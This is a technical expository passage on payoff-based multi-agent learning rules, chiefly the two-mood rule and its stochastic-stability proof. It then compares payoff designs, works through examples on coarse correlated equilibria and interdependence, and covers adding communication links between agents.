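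The form of the acceptance probability, ε^(1−u), is what makes total payoff the deciding quantity. Suppose everybody is discontent and the players happen to play profile a. The probability that they all settle on it in that round is

ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂) × … × ε^(1−uₙ) = ε^(n−W(a)),

because exponents add up when probabilities multiply. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, write out this product for a related method. In the vehicle game with equal-share payoffs, dividing all values by slightly more than 10 gives a total payoff of about 1.4 for a split and 1.0 for both vehicles on L. With ε = 0.01, the vehicles settle on a split in about 6.3 per cent of the rounds in which it comes up, and on sharing L in about 1 per cent.

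Trials have to be rare compared with settling, or the group would spend most of its time searching. Settling on a profile a has resistance n − W(a), which is at most n. A trial has resistance c, so any c larger than n is enough to keep trials rare in every game.

The extra constant b in Shah and Marden's acceptance probability, ε^(b(1−u)), matters only when players use different values of b. If all players use the same b, their rule is the original rule with ε^b as the exploration rate and c/b in place of c.

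### What the theorem guarantees

A state is aligned if every player's benchmark payoff is what the benchmark actions currently pay. Marden and colleagues prove that in every interdependent game, a state is stochastically stable if and only if

- the benchmark actions form a profile that maximises W,
- the state is aligned, and
- every player is content.

If ε is small enough, the players therefore spend as large a share of rounds as desired at profiles with the highest total payoff. The theorem does not require the game to have a potential function or an equilibrium. In the vehicle game with equal-share payoffs, the stochastically stable states are the two splits, and neither is an equilibrium.

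The paper's title refers to Pareto optimality, which means that no other profile would make one player better off without making another worse off. Every profile that maximises W has this property, but so do many others. For example, a profile that gives one player almost all the payoff is Pareto optimal if any change would reduce that player's payoff. The theorem is therefore stronger than the title suggests. However, it guarantees nothing about individual players' payoffs, because W increases whenever the others gain more than one player loses.

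The designer has to make sure that W is the system objective, which marginal-contribution payoffs do not do. Suppose two vehicles each hit their target with probability 0.5, and the targets are worth 10 and 1. Sending both vehicles to the first target has an expected value of 7.5, compared with 5.5 for a split. With marginal-contribution payoffs, each vehicle on the shared target receives 2.5, so the total payoff is 5, while a split gives a total of 5.5. The two-mood rule would therefore split the vehicles and lose 2 in expected value. Equal-share payoffs always sum to the objective, so with them the rule would send both vehicles to the first target. The low price of anarchy of equal share does not matter here because the players are not looking for an equilibrium.

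The scale of the payoffs also affects how strongly the rule favours profiles with higher total payoffs. When ε is small, the players spend roughly ε^(−d) times as many rounds at one profile as at another whose total payoff is lower by d. Dividing all payoffs by 20 instead of 10 halves d, which weakens this preference as much as replacing ε by its square root. It is therefore best to scale all players' payoffs by one common factor that brings the largest to just below 1.

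### Proving the theorem

The proof finds the recurrence classes, works out the resistances between them and compares the rooted trees.

With ε = 0, content players never try anything and discontent players never settle. (This is why payoffs must be below 1. A payoff of exactly 1 would give an acceptance probability of ε^0, which is 1 even in this case.) There are two kinds of recurrence class:

- Each aligned state in which everybody is content is a class by itself, because all players repeat their actions for ever. There is one such state for each action profile. Let h be the number of profiles.
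- The states in which everybody is discontent form a single class, because the players keep moving among all profiles at random.

No other state can last. If all players are content but a player's benchmark payoff is out of date, that player notices in the next round and becomes discontent. If only some players are discontent, then by interdependence they have two joint actions that give some content player different payoffs, at least one of which differs from that player's benchmark. The discontent players choose at random, so they eventually play a joint action that gives the content player a payoff different from its benchmark, and it becomes discontent too. The same argument applies to the remaining content players until there are none left.

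Three resistances are needed:

- Going from a content state to the all-discontent class has a resistance of c. One player tries another action and becomes discontent, and the disturbance spreads without any further unlikely event.
- Going from the all-discontent class to the content state at profile a has a resistance of n − W(a). The players hit the profile by chance at no resistance, and each must then accept its payoff.
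- Going directly from one content state to another has a resistance of at least c, because nothing changes in a content state until somebody tries something.

The lowest total resistance of any tree rooted at a class is called its stochastic potential, which has nothing to do with the potential φ of a potential game. For the content state at profile a, a simple tree has an arrow from each of the other h − 1 content states to the all-discontent class, and one arrow from there to a. Its total resistance is

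c(h − 1) + n − W(a).

To show that no tree rooted at a has a lower resistance than the simple one, Marden and colleagues turn an arbitrary such tree into the simple one without raising its resistance. In the arbitrary tree, the route from the all-discontent class to a may pass through m other content states. Leaving each of them requires a trial, which adds at least mc in total. At some point on the route, every player must also accept the payoff it receives at a, which adds n − W(a). Trials and acceptances are separate events, so the route has a resistance of at least mc + n − W(a). Marden and colleagues replace the route with an arrow from the all-discontent class straight to a and an arrow from each of the m content states to the all-discontent class. The new arrows have a total resistance of exactly mc + n − W(a), so the tree's resistance does not rise.

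Some arrows may still lead from one content state to another. Redirecting each of them to the all-discontent class cannot raise the total resistance either, because the old arrow has a resistance of at least c and the new one has exactly c. This produces the simple tree, which therefore has the lowest possible resistance.

The all-discontent class cannot be stochastically stable. A tree rooted at this class needs an arrow out of every content state, each with resistance at least c, so its total resistance is at least ch. Removing the arrow out of the best content state lowers the total by at least c, and adding an arrow from the all-discontent class to that state raises it by n − W. Since c is larger than n, the new tree, rooted at the best content state, has a lower resistance.

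Only the content states are left. Their stochastic potentials all contain the same term c(h − 1), so the profile with the highest W has the lowest potential. The formula does not include the gain a player could make by deviating. This is the main difference from trial-and-error learning, where leaving an equilibrium takes two trials and leaving any other profile takes one. Under the two-mood rule, one trial is enough to leave any profile, so equilibria have no advantage.

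The formulas also show how large c must be for a particular game. The all-discontent class is ruled out whenever c is larger than n − W at the best profile. Interdependent games always have some positive payoff, so c = n is enough, and Shah and Marden state the theorem for c ≥ n. A designer who knows more about the game can use a smaller c. If the best profile gives ten players an average payoff of at least 0.6, then n − W is at most 4 and any c above 4 is enough. With ε = 0.1, a player would try something new about once in 10,000 rounds with c just above 4, instead of once in ten billion with c = 10.

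### The prisoner's dilemma

Marden and colleagues work through an example in which the best profile is not an equilibrium. Two players can each cooperate or defect:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 2/3 |
| **Row defects** | 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Its total payoff is 2/3, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. The game is interdependent because each player's action always affects the other's payoff.

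With c = 2 there are five recurrence classes, and each stochastic potential is the sum of four resistances:

| Root of the tree | Total payoff | Resistance of settling there | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| Only Row defects | 2/3 | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 = 7⅓ |
| Only Column defects | 2/3 | 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 = 7⅓ |
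| Both defect | 2/3 | 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 = 7⅓ |
| Everyone discontent | – | – | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 |

Mutual cooperation has the lowest value, so it is the only stochastically stable state. Direct moves between content states do not lower these values. For example, moving directly from mutual defection to mutual cooperation has a resistance of 2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3, whereas moving from mutual defection to the all-discontent class has a resistance of 2.

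Suppose both players are content with cooperating, ε = 0.001, and the row player tries defecting. Its payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and it keeps the new action with probability ε^(1/3), or 10 per cent. The column player's payoff falls from 1/2 to 0, which it accepts with a probability of only 0.1 per cent. In about 90 per cent of cases, both are now discontent. Even if the row player stays content, the column player is almost certainly choosing at random. Once the column player defects, the row player's payoff falls to 1/3, which it accepts with a probability of 1 per cent, so it can hardly ever hold on to its gain.

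Once both players are searching, each of the four profiles comes up in a quarter of rounds. When both cooperate, they both settle in that round with probability ε, or 0.1 per cent. The probability is ε^(4/3), or 0.01 per cent, at each of the other three profiles. Mutual cooperation is therefore about ten times as likely as any other single profile to end the search.

A search lasts about 1,200 rounds on average, and the players then repeat the profile they settled on for about 500,000 rounds before one of them experiments again. In the long run, they both cooperate in about 75 per cent of rounds at ε = 0.001 and in about 97 per cent at ε = 0.000001. Trial-and-error learning would lead the same players to mutual defection.

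### How this differs from cooperation in repeated games

The folk theorem gives a better-known reason for cooperating in this game. It states, roughly, that if the same players meet repeatedly and care enough about future payoffs, they can sustain an efficient profile as an equilibrium of the repeated game. For example, each player could cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, cooperating for ever is worth (1/2)/(1 − δ). Defecting yields 2/3 in the first round and 1/3 in each later round, which is worth 2/3 + (δ/3)/(1 − δ). Neither player gains by defecting if δ is at least 1/2.

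Marden and colleagues point out that most equilibria of this kind require players to respond to what they have seen the others do. Each player must be able to recognise a defection and, usually, identify the defector. A player using the two-mood rule does not know the game as a whole or the others' actions. In a ten-player game, a player whose payoff falls can tell that something has changed, but not which of the other nine caused it.

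The two-mood rule does not punish anybody either. The column player starts to search when the row player defects, but it responds in the same way when the row player cooperates. If both players are content with defecting and the row player tries cooperating, the column player's payoff rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and at ε = 0.001 the column player becomes discontent with probability 90 per cent. Cooperation prevails because the players are more likely to settle on it after each disturbance.

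The two results also apply to different kinds of player. In the folk theorem's equilibria, players cooperate out of self-interest, whereas under the two-mood rule they cooperate because the designer has programmed all of them to follow it. Shah and Marden prove that for any payoff-based rule that maximises total payoff in all interdependent games, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to another rule. However, the two-mood rule selects one outcome, while the folk theorem does not predict which outcome will occur. For example, always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the players are.

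### Later versions of the rule

A player that becomes discontent because its payoff has risen seems to be making a mistake. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, call this behaviour unintuitive and change the rule so that it no longer happens. In their version, which they call IODL, a content player tries a new action with probability ε and reacts to payoffs as follows:

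| What the content player did | Payoff below benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated its benchmark action | Become discontent | Change nothing | Stay content and store the new payoff |
| Tried another action | Keep old benchmarks | Keep old benchmarks | Adopt the new action and payoff with a probability that may depend on the gain, otherwise keep old benchmarks |

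A discontent player accepts a payoff of u with probability ε^F(u), where F never increases with u and stays below 1/n. The total resistance of all n players accepting is therefore below 1, the resistance of a trial, so settling is again easier than leaving a settled state. If F is a decreasing linear function, the stochastically stable states are again the content, aligned states with the highest total payoff.

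One trial can still disrupt any profile, even if the trial benefits only the other players. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma are content with defecting, and the row player tries cooperating. It receives 0 and goes back to defecting. The column player receives 2/3 and stores it as its benchmark payoff. In the next round it becomes discontent because it receives 1/3 again, which is now below its benchmark.

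Taupin and colleagues also let payoffs reach 1 and make players with a benchmark payoff of 1 stop experimenting. If some profile gives every player a payoff of 1, the group reaches such a profile with probability 1 and stays there. Under the original rule, players never stop experimenting, so they can only spend a large share of their time at the best profile. *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality* (Menon and Baras, 2013) instead makes players converge under the original rule by lowering ε over time.

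The theorem describes the rule's behaviour as ε goes to zero, and a real group may never get close to that limit. Kiremitci and colleagues tested the original rule on a game with ten players, two actions each and random payoffs. They ran it for ten billion rounds with values of ε between 0.00001 and 0.5. Even with the best ε, the players spent a negligible share of rounds at the optimum, and their total payoff was about 11 per cent below the maximum on average. The general theorem requires c to be at least 10, so a player with ε = 0.1 makes at most one trial per ten billion rounds on average. A larger ε makes trials more frequent but weakens the rule's bias towards the best of the 1,024 profiles.

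Kiremitci and colleagues keep the acceptance probability and drop the rest of the rule, but each player must broadcast one bit per round. All players act at random for a fixed number of rounds. After each round, a player with payoff u broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−u) and a 0 otherwise. Whenever all players broadcast a 1, each adds one point to the action it has just played. After the last of these rounds, each player always plays its action with the most points.

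Among the rounds in which everyone broadcasts a 1, profile a has a share of exactly

ε^(−W(a)) / Σ_b ε^(−W(b)), where the sum runs over all profiles b.

This is the formula for log-linear learning with the total payoff in place of the potential. Players see their own actions but not whole profiles, so their separate choices are sure to form the best profile only if it has more weight than all the others combined. The method therefore requires a single best profile and a small enough ε. In the prisoner's dilemma, with four profiles and a gap of 1/3 between the best total payoff and the next best, ε must be below 4⁻³, or 1/64. But the game does not have to be interdependent. A player can also set a minimum payoff and broadcast a 1 only when it receives more than this. The group then finds the best profile among those that give every player more than its minimum.

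### Reaching the best coarse correlated equilibrium

The two-mood rule reaches the highest total payoff, but often at a profile where some player would gain by changing its action. Borowski, Marden and Shamma extend the idea to reach outcomes that are also a kind of equilibrium, which requires the players to have a common random signal.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution q over action profiles. Each player must expect at least as much from following q as from committing in advance to any fixed action while the others follow q:

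Σ_a q(a)·Uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ_a q(a)·Uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action x of that player,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions in a. Every finite game has at least one. The efficient one is the one with the highest expected total payoff. Borowski and colleagues use this game as an example:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Centre | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.85, 0.75 |
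| **Row plays Middle** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0.75, 0.85 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The best profiles are (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), each with a total payoff of 1.6. Neither is an equilibrium, because at (Top, Right) the column player could switch to Centre and receive 1 instead of 0.75, and at (Bottom, Left) the row player could make the same gain by switching to Middle. In the efficient coarse correlated equilibrium, the players use each profile half the time, so each player expects 0.8. If the row player committed to Middle, it would receive 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. The column player would also average 0.5 by committing to Centre, and any other fixed action would give either player even less.

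Randomising does not raise the total payoff, because the expected total of a distribution cannot be higher than the total at its best profile. The two-mood rule already reaches 1.6 here. The benefits of randomising are that no player would be better off with a fixed action and that the outcome is harder to predict. Borowski and colleagues give the example of two teams with opposite interests, where a team that always plays the same profile can be exploited by the other.

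In each round, all players see the same random number z between 0 and 1. A strategy is a list of actions, and each player divides the interval from 0 to 1 into as many equal parts as its list has entries. If z falls in the third part, the player plays the third action. With the lists (Top, Bottom) and (Right, Left), the players play (Top, Right) when z is below one half and (Bottom, Left) otherwise. The designer sets the maximum length of the lists. With three actions and a maximum length of 2, each player has 3 + 9 = 12 strategies. In Borowski and colleagues' other example, the efficient distribution mixes six profiles equally, so the players need lists of length 6 and each has 1,092 strategies.

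Players now have a benchmark strategy instead of a benchmark action. Because payoffs vary with the signal even when nobody changes strategy, players compare averages over long phases. Each period has three phases of equal length:

1. **Evaluation.** All players follow their benchmark strategies and record their average payoffs.
2. **Trial.** A content player usually keeps its benchmark strategy, but with a probability of ε^c it ignores the signal and plays one fixed action throughout the phase. A discontent player follows a strategy drawn at random from its full list.
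3. **Acceptance.** A content player that made a trial repeats the trial action if its average payoff was higher than in the evaluation phase by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise goes back to its benchmark strategy. A discontent player repeats the strategy it has just drawn. All others follow their benchmark strategies.

The strategy from the acceptance phase becomes the new benchmark. A content player that made no trial becomes discontent if its average payoff fell by more than the tolerance between the evaluation phase and the acceptance phase. Otherwise it becomes discontent only with a tiny probability ε^(2c). A content player that made a trial stays content. A discontent player with an average payoff of u in the acceptance phase becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), as in the two-mood rule.

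A coarse correlated equilibrium requires that no player could get a higher payoff by switching to a fixed action, and content players test exactly these switches. At such an equilibrium, a single trial fails and the player returns to its benchmark strategy before the acceptance phase. The other players compare only the evaluation and acceptance phases, so they do not react to the trial. Leaving the equilibrium therefore takes two trials, or one of the tiny-probability events, and has a resistance of at least 2c. From any other content state, one successful trial is enough to leave, with a resistance of c.

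The journal version, Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2018), in *Learning to Play Efficient Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, gives the resulting stochastic potentials. Let E be the number of content states that are coarse correlated equilibria, and O the number of other content states. The stochastic potential of a state with an expected total payoff of W is

- cO + 2c(E − 1) + n − W if it is an equilibrium, and
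- c(O − 1) + 2cE + n − W if it is not.

An equilibrium therefore has an advantage of c over a non-equilibrium with the same total payoff. Differences in total payoff can be worth at most n, which is less than c, so an equilibrium always ranks above a non-equilibrium. Among equilibria, the one with the highest total payoff ranks first. In the example, always playing (Top, Right) gives the same total payoff as the efficient equilibrium but has a disadvantage of c.

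The theorem requires an interdependent game and covers only the distributions that the players' lists can produce. If these distributions include a coarse correlated equilibrium, then for small enough ε the players follow the most efficient one with a probability as close to 1 as desired in all sufficiently late rounds. If they include none, the players use only profiles with the highest total payoff, as under the two-mood rule.

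The proof requires the tolerance to equal ε, and phases of at least 1/ε^(nc+2) rounds. For two players and ε = 0.01, that is more than a trillion rounds per phase. Borowski and colleagues note that a larger, fixed tolerance allows shorter phases and often gives similar results. In simulations of the example, they set the tolerance to 0.14 and ran the algorithm 20 times for each ε, with 100,000 iterations per run. In the second half of the runs, the players spent this share of the time at the efficient equilibrium:

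| Exploration rate ε | Share of time |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.015 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 87% |

They did not simulate smaller values because learning becomes too slow.

A payoff-based rule can also reach an efficient coarse correlated equilibrium without a signal. Marden (2017), in *Selecting efficient correlated equilibria through distributed learning*, proves this for games with generic payoffs (roughly, payoffs without coincidental ties). According to Borowski and colleagues, the players in that design go through a fixed cycle of profiles, and the share of rounds spent at each profile matches the equilibrium. In the game where the efficient distribution mixes six profiles, they would visit the six in a fixed order. A regular schedule is useful for tasks such as carrying data back and forth between sites, but an opponent who has watched one full cycle can predict what the players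 will do next.

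## Checking that the payoffs and the learning rule fit

Different learning rules steer players towards different kinds of profile. A payoff design fits a rule only if the profile that the rule steers players towards also has a high system objective G. The same payoffs can therefore lead players to the optimum under one rule but not under another.

| Rule | Where the players spend most rounds when ε is small | Conditions on the game | Payoffs that fit |
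|---|---|---|---|
| Safe experimentation | The highest common payoff | All players receive the same payoff | The system objective for everyone |
| Simple experimentation | Any pure equilibrium | Weakly acyclic | A sharing rule with a high price of anarchy |
| Payoff-based log-linear learning | The highest potential | Exact potential | Marginal contribution or tolls |
| Trial-and-error learning | The equilibrium with the highest total payoff | Interdependent, with a pure equilibrium | Payoffs that add up to G and make a good profile an equilibrium |
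| Two-mood rule | The highest total payoff W | Interdependent, payoffs from 0 to just below 1 | Payoffs that add up to G, such as equal share or measured output |

The price of anarchy is useful for the second row because it bounds the loss at the worst equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues present their guarantees as valid for any learning rule that reaches an equilibrium. The two-mood rule may keep the players at a profile that is not an equilibrium, so these guarantees do not apply. A designer who uses the two-mood rule has to check that W and G are highest at the same profile.

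### Example A: two targets

Two players each choose one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.4. This is the first vehicle game with all values divided by ten. Halving the payoffs keeps them below 1, as the two-mood rule requires:

| Profile | Value covered | Equal-share payoffs | Total | Marginal-contribution payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the first target | 1.0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
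| One on each target | 1.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both on the second target | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

As in the vehicle game, the only equilibrium under equal share has both players on the first target, and this profile also has the highest potential. Simple experimentation, log-linear learning and trial-and-error learning therefore all lead to a covered value of 1.0, while the two-mood rule leads to 1.4. With marginal-contribution payoffs, the only equilibria are the two profiles in which the players choose different targets, and all four rules lead to 1.4.

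### Example B: overlapping sets

Example A may suggest that marginal contribution is safe with every rule, but the two-mood rule can fail with it, as it did for the vehicles that hit their target half the time. This can happen in covering problems too. Suppose player 1 chooses either the pair {x, p} or the single resource {s}, and player 2 chooses either {x, y} or {s}. Resource x is worth 1, p and y are worth 0.3 each, and s is worth 0.1. Again with all payoffs halved:

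| Player 1 | Player 2 | Value covered | Equal-share payoffs | Total | Marginal-contribution payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, p} | {x, y} | 1.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| {x, p} | {s} | 1.4 | 0.65, 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.65, 0.05 | 0.7 |
| {s} | {x, y} | 1.4 | 0.05, 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.05, 0.65 | 0.7 |
| {s} | {s} | 0.1 | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.05 | 0, 0 | 0 |

At the optimum both players cover x. Because x would stay covered if either one left, marginal contribution gives neither player any payoff for it. The total payoff drops to 0.3, and the two-mood rule favours leaving one player on s. With c = 2, the stochastic potential is 7.7 for the optimum and 7.3 for each of the two profiles worth 1.4. Under equal share, the optimum has the highest total payoff and the two-mood rule finds it.

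The other three rules reach 1.6 with either design, because the pair gives each player a higher payoff than s whatever the other does. With marginal contribution, log-linear learning would be sure to favour the optimum even without this payoff advantage, because the potential is G.

In any covering problem, the marginal-contribution payoffs add up to the value of the resources that exactly one player chose. This sum is never higher than G and equals G when no players share a resource. The two-mood rule is therefore safe with marginal contribution if there is an optimal profile in which no players share a resource and the rule's other conditions hold. Example A has such a profile, but example B does not.

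Under equal share, the two-mood rule favours the optimum only weakly, because the gap in total payoff is just 0.1. At ε = 0.01, the players spend about 1.6 times as many rounds at the optimum as at each profile worth 1.4.

### Example C: two equilibria

Trial-and-error learning can also favour a worse equilibrium when payoffs are marginal contributions. Suppose X is worth 1, P and Y are worth 0.7 each, and Q and R are worth 0.4 each. Player 1 chooses {X, P} or {Y, Q}, and player 2 chooses {X, Y} or {P, R}. If both choose their first option, they cover X, P and Y, worth 2.4. If both choose their second, they cover Y, Q, P and R, worth 2.2. With marginal contribution, both profiles are equilibria. Before halving, each player receives 0.7 in the first profile and 1.1 in the second, so trial-and-error learning favours the second, which is worth less. With equal share, only the first profile is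 an equilibrium.

The three examples give these covered values when ε is small:

| Rule | A, equal share | A, marginal contribution | B, equal share | B, marginal contribution | C, equal share | C, marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple experimentation | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 or 2.2 |
| Payoff-based log-linear learning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Trial-and-error learning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
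| Two-mood rule | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Two combinations reach the optimum in all three examples: log-linear learning with marginal contribution, where G is the potential, and the two-mood rule with equal share, where G is the total payoff.

### Systems that stop early

A payoff design can also be wrong for the time available. Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games*, study players who start with no resources and take turns choosing their best response. They prove that payoffs with the best price of anarchy can perform arbitrarily badly if the players stop after one pass.

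The sharing rule optimised for covering problems shows how this can happen, because it pays each player less the more crowded a resource is. Suppose ten players can all reach a target worth 1, and each also has a private target. The first player's private target is worth slightly less than 1, the second's slightly less than 0.418 (the share that each of two players receives), and so on. Choosing in turn, each player gets a slightly higher payoff from the common target, so after one pass all ten are there and cover a value of 1, out of about 3.4. In a second pass, the first five players leave, raising the covered value to about 3.0. With marginal-contribution payoffs, the first pass alone would have covered about 2.4.

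For objectives in which additional players bring diminishing returns, Konda and colleagues state the guarantees in terms of the curvature C, which is 0 if every additional player adds as much as the first and 1 if the extra value eventually vanishes. The best possible guarantee is 1 − C/2 after one pass and 1 − C/e with unlimited time. In the worst case, more passes do not raise the one-pass guarantee. For covering problems C is 1, so the guarantees are 0.5 and 0.632. *Balancing Asymptotic and Transient Efficiency Guarantees in Set Covering Games* (2021) also finds a significant misalignment between the goals of good short-run and long-run performance. Players in these models know the payoff of each of their options, so the results are only a warning for payoff-based players, who need far longer to find a best response.

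### The interdependence condition

Trial-and-error learning and the two-mood rule also need the right pattern of influence between players. Formally, a game is interdependent if, for every profile a and every non-empty group J that leaves out at least one player, there are a player i outside J and actions a′_J for the members of J such that

Uᵢ(a′_J, a₋J) ≠ Uᵢ(a_J, a₋J),

where a₋J stands for the unchanged actions of everybody outside J. The condition makes discontent spread. Without it, some players can stay content for ever while others search, and the proof for the two-mood rule breaks down.

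Marden and colleagues show with a small game that the result can then be inefficient:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 |

The row player receives 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B whatever the column player does, but its choice affects the column player's payoff. The best profile is (B, B), with a total payoff of 1, but the two-mood rule favours (A, A), with a total of 3/4.

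Without interdependence, there are two extra recurrence classes, in which the row player is content with A or with B while the column player searches. Take c = 2. In the tree rooted at (A, A), the three other content states each have an exit resistance of 2. The remaining arrows are:

- from both players searching to the row player settling on A: 0.5
- from there to the column player settling on A: 0.75
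- from the row player content with B to the column player settling on B: 0.25

The total resistance is 7.5. The tree rooted at (B, B) also includes the last two arrows, but the row player has to settle on B instead of A, at a resistance of 0.75, which brings the total to 7.75. The column player's payoffs contribute the same amount to both trees, so the difference between the totals comes only from the row player's payoff. If the row player's payoff from B were 0.49 instead of 1/4, the rule would still favour A, however much the column player lost.

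No payoff-based rule can solve this problem in general. Suppose the column player receives 1/4 instead of 3/4 at (B, B), which makes (A, A) the best profile. The row player's payoffs are the same in both games, so any payoff-based rule makes it behave the same way in both, although it should choose B in the original game and A in the modified one. Taupin and colleagues give the general reason. If a player benefits from an action that harms the others, and they cannot induce it to switch, a distributed rule can avoid getting stuck only by making players leave actions that seem optimal to them. Shah and Marden show that a player who always repeats one action can also create this situation in an otherwise interdependent game.

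The wind farm, which Marden and colleagues use to motivate the two-mood rule, may have the same problem. Menon and Baras (2013), in *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization*, point out that a wind farm need not be interdependent. In a steady wind, the turbines further back do not affect the front turbine's output. Like the row player, the front turbine would learn to maximise its own output, however much this reduced the output of the others.

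### Separate groups and private tasks

A game made up of completely separate sub-games is not interdependent, but the two-mood rule can still maximise its total payoff. Suppose two vehicles choose among targets in the north and two others among targets in the south. If each pair's game is interdependent, the rule leads each pair to its own best profile, and together these profiles maximise the total payoff of all four vehicles.

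Partial separation is more dangerous. If example A also had a target M, worth 0.3, that only player 1 could reach, the optimum would still be one player on each of the original targets, with a value of 1.4. But player 2 cannot change player 1's payoff of 0.15 while player 1 is on M, so player 1 can stay content there while player 2 searches.

With equal share and c = 2, the two-mood rule now favours the profile with player 1 on M and player 2 on the first target, which covers only 1.3. The trees rooted at this profile and at an optimal split differ only in the arrow out of the class in which both players are searching. In the first tree, only player 1 has to settle, on M, at a resistance of 0.85. In the second, both players have to settle, at a resistance of 1.3, because a split lasts only if both accept it.

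Here the scale of the payoffs also affects which profile the rule favours. If the designer divides all values by 1.05 instead of 2, the resistances become 0.71 for M and 0.67 for the split, and the rule favours the optimum. In an interdependent game, scaling all payoffs by the same factor changes only how strongly the rule favours the best profile.

The two-mood rule can still favour the optimum when a player has a private task. In the earlier game with targets L, M and T, only vehicle 1 can reach M and only vehicle 2 can reach T. The same kind of calculation, with equal share and all values divided by 20, shows that the rule favours the optimum of 19. The theorem does not cover this game, so the designer has to work out the trees or run simulations.

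### Testing an assignment problem

Checking interdependence directly means checking every group of players at every profile, and 30 players with four actions each have about 10¹⁸ profiles. Simple assignment problems have a much shorter test. Suppose there are at least two targets, each player picks one, and the payoff on a target strictly falls with each additional player, as it does under equal share. The game is then interdependent if and only if every player can reach every target.

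To see why, suppose some player cannot reach some target r, and everyone who can reach r chooses it. The remaining players can neither join nor leave r, so as a group they cannot change any payoff there. If instead every player can reach every target, any group can change the payoff of any player outside it by leaving or joining that player's target.

Pradelski and Young give a traffic example that passes for the same reason, since drivers who are free to choose any route can switch to one that another driver is using. They also note that games with generic payoffs, which have no ties, are always interdependent. Assignment problems usually have many ties, because a player's payoff stays the same when others move between distant targets. Players often have limited range too, so many assignment problems fail the test.

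Marginal contribution payoffs violate interdependence in covering problems with three or more players, even if every player can reach every target. If all players but one are on the same target, each of them receives 0 whatever the remaining player does. If vehicles hit with a probability below 1, each additional vehicle on a target slightly lowers the payoffs of the others there, so marginal contribution satisfies the condition.

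When players choose sets of resources, a problem arises if some but not all of them can pick options whose resources no outsider can join or leave. This cannot happen in Example B, because every option includes x or s, and the other player can join or leave either one. The private resources p and y therefore cause no problem.

Simple experimentation and log-linear learning do not need interdependence. If players have private tasks and someone can compute their marginal contributions, payoff-based log-linear learning is the more natural choice. On a wind farm, where nobody can compute marginal contributions, the designer can add communication instead.

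### Replacing the condition with a few messages

Menon and Baras let each player broadcast one bit per round: 1 if it is content and 0 if it is discontent. A content player that receives a 0 becomes discontent unless it ignores the message, which happens with a small probability, a fixed positive power of ε. Otherwise, their method closely follows the two-mood rule.

To decide which communication links to install, the designer draws two graphs for each profile. The interaction graph has an arrow from j to i if j alone can change i's payoff at that profile. The communication graph has an arrow from j to i if i hears j. Players do not need to know who hears them. Menon and Baras prove that the probability of playing an optimal profile tends to 1 if ε falls slowly enough and the two graphs combined are strongly connected at every profile, meaning that the arrows lead from any player to any other.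 If the interaction graph alone is strongly connected at every profile, the game is interdependent and the players need no messages.

In example A with the private target M, one link from player 2 to player 1 is enough. Player 1 can always change player 2's payoff, and the link lets player 2 influence player 1 when player 1 is on M. On a wind farm, turbines at the back would need to be able to signal to those at the front, directly or through other turbines.

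Menon and Baras tested the effect of adding one communication link to a game in which three players want to minimise their total cost. Player 3's cost depends only on its own action and is 0.25 for l and 0.1 for h. The profile (l, l, l) has the lowest total cost, 0.45. Without communication, player 3 chose h and the other two did the best they could given that choice, which led to (h, h, h) at a total cost of 0.6. With a link from player 1 to player 3, the players found (l, l, l).

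More interaction than necessary can slow the players down. In another simulation, ten players stood in a circle, and each player's cost was the average action of all players within q places, including itself. The graph is strongly connected for every value of q. The players spent 94 per cent of rounds at the optimum for q = 1, 62 per cent for q = 2 and 44 per cent for q = 5. When each player instead affected only the next one in the circle, the researchers found that installed links worked best in the opposite direction, so that each player hears from the one it affects.

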